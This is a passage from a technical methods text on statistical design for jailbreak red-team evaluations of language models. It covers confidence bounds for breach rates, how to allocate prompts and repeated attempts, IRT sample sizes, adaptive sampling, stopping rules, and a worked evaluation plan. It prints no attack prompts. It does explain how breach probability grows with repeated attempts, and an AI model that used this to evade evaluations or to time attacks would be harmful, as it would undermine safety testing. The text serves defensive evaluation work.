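If a prompt produces no breaches in n attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach probability p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from −log(0.05) = 2.996. After 100 attempts without a breach, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that p is below about 3%. (The two-sided Wilson interval reaches slightly higher, to 3.7%.) A prompt with p = 3% has a 95% chance of at least one breach in the next 100 attempts, so the test does little to rule out a breach by an attacker who makes 100 more.

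To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the evaluator would have to lower the bound on p to 0.05%, which takes about 5,800 attempts without a breach. In general, showing this 5% limit takes about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make.

With partial pooling and the Beta(0.4, 4) population from the earlier examples, a prompt with no breaches in 100 attempts has a posterior mean breach probability of 0.4% and a 24% chance of a breach in the next 100. This chance is lower than the earlier 95% because it averages over all the plausible values of p instead of assuming the worst case. The 24% also depends on the assumed shape of the population near zero, which the data hardly constrain.

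### More prompts or more repeats?

Suppose an evaluator tests K prompts n times each. Write σ² for the variance of p between prompts and w for the average of p(1 − p), the chance variation within a prompt. For prompts sampled from a wider population, the variance of the average breach rate is

σ² / K + w / (K · n) = (nσ² + w) / T

where T = K · n is the total number of responses. For a fixed T, this grows with n, as the design effect implies, so the best plan for the average is one attempt on each of as many prompts as possible.

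Estimating the spread of p, by contrast, requires repeated attempts at the same prompt. With 10,000 attempts in total, two on each of 5,000 prompts give 5,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, while ten on each of 1,000 prompts give 45,000. Pairs from one prompt overlap because they share responses, so each further attempt per prompt helps less, and eventually the loss from having fewer prompts outweighs the gain.

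The next table shows standard errors for several ways to allocate 10,000 responses, again with a Beta(0.4, 4) population. The column for α, which determines how quickly ASR@N approaches 100%, uses a formula Feng and colleagues derive for the beta-binomial fit. The last column shows the typical error of a partially pooled estimate for one prompt, assuming a known population distribution.

| Prompts × attempts | Average rate (points) | α | One prompt's p (points) |
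|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.29 | not identifiable | 11.2 |
| 5,000 × 2 | 0.31 | 0.053 | 10.3 |
| 2,000 × 5 | 0.38 | 0.037 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.47 | 0.035 | 6.8 |
| 200 × 50 | 0.91 | 0.048 | 3.5 |
| 100 × 100 | 1.26 | 0.061 | 2.5 |

Of these plans, 1,000 prompts with ten attempts each gives the best estimate of α and loses fairly little precision in the average. A safer model would probably need more attempts per prompt, because most pairs of responses would contain no breach.

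Real evaluators can rarely choose any row they like. Public benchmarks often have only a few hundred prompts, and with 100 prompts the standard error of the average cannot fall below 1.24 points, however many attempts the evaluator makes. This floor disappears if the claim concerns only those 100 prompts. Writing and checking a new prompt also costs more than sampling another response. If a new prompt costs as much as c responses, the variance of the average for a given total cost is lowest at

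n = √(c · w / σ²)

For a beta population, w / σ² equals α + β, which is 4.4 here. If a new prompt costs as much as 100 responses, the best plan for estimating the average breach probability is therefore to make 21 attempts per prompt rather than one.

Feng and colleagues simulated how estimates of α and β improve with more data, using 159 prompts and the same Beta(0.4, 4) population. They found that the estimates improved markedly between 5 and 10 attempts per prompt, and they describe the results with 50 attempts as nearly indistinguishable from those with 1,000. Their formula gives a standard error for α of 0.130 with 5 attempts, 0.088 with 10, 0.054 with 50 and 0.040 with 1,000. Going from 50 to 1,000 therefore still cuts the standard error by about a quarter, but it takes twenty times as many attempts. Adding prompts keeps improving the estimates, because doubling their number always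 halves the variance.

The forecasts on real jailbreak data were more accurate with more attempts per prompt and with more prompts. Raising the number of attempts from 50 to 200 per prompt cut the average error for ASR@1000 from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points. With attempts held fixed, fitting the distribution to only 40 of the 159 prompts raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

An evaluator can use the standard error of α to calculate an interval for a forecast. With 159 prompts and 100 attempts each, the standard error is about 0.05. If α = 0.4 and ASR@100 is 74%, the forecast for ASR@1000 is 89.5%, and Feng and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 91.5%. This interval treats the observed ASR@100 as exact. If the 159 prompts are a sample from a wider population, ASR@100 itself has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the interval is too narrow for claims about that population.

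### How many models does IRT need?

The number of different models is usually the main constraint in IRT, because a prompt's difficulty b and discrimination a are estimated by comparing models on that prompt. Fisher information gives a rough idea of how many models are enough. In the Rasch model, each response adds P(safe) · (1 − P(safe)) to the information about b. For a 2PL prompt with a = 1, each response adds (θ − b)² times that amount to the information about a, so a model whose robustness θ equals the prompt's difficulty adds no information about a.

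The margins below are for 95% intervals. They assume one response per model, known values of θ with a standard deviation of 1, and no model-specific quirks on particular prompts. The rarely breached prompt has b = −4, so it breaches an average model 1.8% of the time.

| Number of models | b, prompt with b = 0 | b, rarely breached prompt | a, prompt with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±1.1 | ±3.0 | ±1.3 |
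| 192 | ±0.3 | ±0.9 | ±0.4 |
| 1,000 | ±0.14 | ±0.4 | ±0.16 |

About 75 models are enough to estimate the difficulty of a well-matched prompt to within 0.5, which is adequate if difficulties range over several units. The same margin on a discrimination of 1 would give a range of 0.5 to 1.5, and narrowing it to ±0.2 takes about 670 models. For the rarely breached prompt, estimating difficulty to within 0.5 takes nearly 600 models. With only 16, there is a more than 50% chance that every model refuses the prompt, in which case its difficulty b has no finite estimate without a prior.

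Human exams with thousands of test-takers easily meet such requirements, but studies of language models rarely do. The Rasch model is therefore the safer default when a study has only a few dozen language models. A 2PL fit to fewer than several hundred language models will depend heavily on its priors.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a split-half test with fewer than 100 models in each half. The HarmBench prompts that were most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other half without priors, compared with 76% with priors. AdvBench showed the same pattern. Part of the improvement comes from shrinking extreme estimates in the first half, so the test does not show that the priors made it much easier to identify the right 25 prompts.

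Repeated responses also help, but with diminishing returns. In the single-trait simulation by Zhang and colleagues, increasing the number of responses per cell from one to ten added 49 percentage points to the share of variation explained by one dimension, and increasing it to thirty added only about 12 more. They chose ten responses per cell as a compromise between validity and cost.

More responses cannot average out the quirks of particular models. If these have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the standard error of b for a well-matched prompt is roughly

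√((1 + 4.84 / n) / M)

for M models with n responses each. With 16 models, this is 0.60 for one response, 0.30 for ten and 0.25 for an unlimited number. To get below 0.25, the evaluator has to add models.

### Letting early results guide the sampling

Giving every prompt the same number of attempts can be wasteful. If the evaluator only wants to know which prompts have p above 0.2, a prompt with no breaches in 20 attempts needs little further testing, while p for a prompt with four breaches in 20 could be on either side of the threshold.

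Kher and colleagues use this idea to estimate how many prompts have a success probability above a chosen threshold. Their method keeps a beta posterior for each prompt's success probability and calculates the posterior probability γ that it is below the threshold. The variance of the estimated count is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over the prompts. Before sampling each new response, the method calculates how much one more response to each prompt would reduce this variance on average, and samples the prompt with the largest reduction. In the example above, with a prior of Beta(0.5, 0.5), the prompt with four breaches contributes about a hundred times as much variance as the one with none.

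The method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on average than equal sampling for household tasks in a simulated environment and for web-search questions. It needed over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two models' answers. On JailbreakBench, where the aim was to count the prompts that GPT-4o mini refuses more often than a threshold rate, the reduction depended on the threshold. The method needed 84% fewer responses at a threshold of 0.5 and 54% fewer at 0.8. At 0.9 it never matched the final accuracy of equal sampling, and at 0.95 it needed no fewer responses.

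The rule of three explains why strict thresholds are difficult. Confirming that a model refuses a prompt more than 95% of the time takes about 59 attempts without a breach, but the budget was 50 per prompt. Adaptive sampling saves attempts on easy prompts, and there are few of these when nearly every prompt needs that many attempts. It would probably help least at refusal rates well above 95%, which safety evaluators often care about.

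The method was also slow to reach every prompt. With 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, it had sampled only 26 prompts after 100 responses and needed 400 responses to cover them all. An evaluator should therefore start with a few attempts on every prompt.

Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior based on all their stored responses. With ten responses per prompt, equal sampling's error was 3.0 times as large as the adaptive method's on the household tasks and 3.4 times as large on the web-search questions. When they measured error against the number of prompts whose raw success rates exceeded the threshold, these ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11. That number is noisy because each prompt had only 20 responses, but the adaptive method's advantage is mainly in how quickly it reaches the answer that exhaustive sampling would give.

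Adaptive sampling can also worsen the errors caused by a wrong statistical model. Kher and colleagues tested this on two judges that rated the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5. For some responses, one judge's ratings were mostly at the two ends of the scale. A model that assumed a single bell-shaped trait behind each set of ratings could not represent this, and its 90% intervals contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs. The adaptive method had concentrated on the items that the model described badly, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value sooner. With a model that did not restrict the ratings in this way, the intervals from adaptive sampling contained the true value in 98% to 100% of runs. These were not jailbreak data, but fitting a beta distribution to breach probabilities whose distribution has two peaks could cause similar problems.

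The best allocation also depends on the goal. Kazdan and colleagues' dynamic sampling favours prompts with few breaches because it is designed to forecast ASR@N. But uneven sampling can make forecasts worse if it isn't based on earlier results. When Feng and colleagues gave each prompt a random number of attempts, anywhere from a single attempt to twice the average, their forecasts were less accurate than with equal attempts and the same average budget.

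### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can also fix the desired precision instead of the budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that updates a hierarchical model during an evaluation. The software ends the evaluation when the 97% interval for the average score is narrower than a chosen width, or when further responses barely narrow it. In tests on nine capability evaluations with about 2,000 planned responses each, stopping at a width of 5 percentage points would have made 57% to 97% of the responses unnecessary. For the three evaluations with right-or-wrong scores, the reduction was 59% to 84%, and stopping early changed the average score by 0.6 points on average.

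The lowest success rate in those tests was about 5%, and an interval 5 points wide is too coarse for rare breaches. For example, an interval from 0 to 4% would satisfy the rule but include both negligible and serious risks.

Stopping early is especially risky when the breach rate is near zero, because a run of safe responses quickly produces a narrow interval. The software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is very low. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, the stopping rule ended sampling after 910 responses with an estimate of 0.8%, compared with 120 responses and an estimate of 2.7% without this safeguard.

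This safeguard applies only to rates near zero, so anyone using it in a jailbreak evaluation has to score breaches as 1. If safe responses score 1 instead, a breach rate of 1% becomes a success rate of 99%, which gets no extra protection. The simulation used the safeguard when the estimated rate was below 10%, but the software's default threshold is 1%. The estimate after 120 responses was 2.7%, which is above that default, so the simulation might have stopped just as early with the standard settings.

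The intervals can be too narrow even when the statistical model is right. Pilditch simulated data from a beta-binomial population and fitted both a beta-binomial model and the software's own model. With either model, nominal 94% intervals contained the population's true average only about 80% of the time. A likely reason is that the intervals describe the average over the tested items, while the true value was the average over the whole population they were drawn from. In that simulation, differences between items and chance variation within them contributed equally to the error. Leaving out the differences between items would reduce coverage from 94% to about 82%, close to the observed 80%. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new prompts should therefore include the variation between prompts in the interval before using it to decide when to stop.

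### A plan for 10,000 responses

Suppose an evaluator has 500 harmful prompts, one model and one attack, and expects a population roughly like Beta(0.4, 4). The aim is to estimate the average and the spread, identify prompts with p above 0.2, and check whether the apparently safe prompts really are safe. One reasonable plan is:

| Purpose | Prompts | Further attempts on each | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
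| Average and population distribution | all 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Check of apparently safe prompts | 30 chosen at random from those with no breaches | 100 | 3,000 |
| Prompts near the threshold of 0.2 | about 76 with two or three breaches | about 20, allocated adaptively | 1,500 |
| Most dangerous prompts | about 10 with six or more breaches | 50 | 500 |

The opening round estimates the average to within about 1.3 percentage points and α to within about 0.1, both with 95% confidence. The evaluator should calculate the plain average from this round alone, because the later rounds oversample certain prompts. A hierarchical model can use the responses from all rounds, provided it also includes the prompts that received no further attempts.

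About 296 of the 500 prompts should have no breaches in the opening round. If the beta distribution is right, around 17 of the 30 chosen for the check will breach at least once in their next 100 attempts, though chance alone could put the count anywhere from 12 to 22. A count well below 12 would mean that the benchmark has more very safe prompts than the fit implies and that the fit's forecasts of ASR@N are too high, while a count well above 22 would mean the forecasts are too low.

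This check needs human readers because a judge with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 30 false reports in the 3,000 responses, enough to make most of the 30 prompts look breached even if none were. Someone should read every reported breach, and the evaluator should expect around 110 of them. A smaller random sample of the other responses could be used to estimate how many breaches the judge misses.

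For a prompt near the threshold, 20 more attempts narrow the interval considerably. A prompt with three breaches in ten attempts has a 95% interval of 6% to 48%, and a total of six in 30 narrows it to roughly 8% to 33%. Some prompts will remain unclassified, and the evaluator should report them as such. The evaluator runs fresh attempts on the most dangerous prompts because the highest counts in the first round are partly due to chance. Fifty new attempts per prompt give an estimate unaffected by how the prompt was selected, with a margin of error of at most about 14 percentage points.

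A small pilot, perhaps 50 prompts with ten attempts each, would show whether the assumed population is realistic. If the average p is only 0.1%, the opening round will yield about five breaches. That would place the average between about 0.03% and 0.23%, before allowing for differences between prompts, but is far too few to estimate α. In that case, the evaluator should use the remaining responses for more attempts at the prompts that breached and at a random sample of the others, and should report upper bounds rather than a fitted distribution.

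An evaluator who wants IRT estimates has to divide the same budget of 10,000 responses among models. With 100 prompts, the evaluator could collect two responses per prompt from each of 50 different models. The standard error for the difficulty of a well-matched prompt would then be about 0.26, if the models' quirks have a standard deviation of 1. Sampling 16 models six times per prompt would use almost as many responses and give a standard error of 0.34. Sampling 100 models once per prompt would give 0.24, slightly better than with 50 models, but the data could not then separate the models' quirks from chance.
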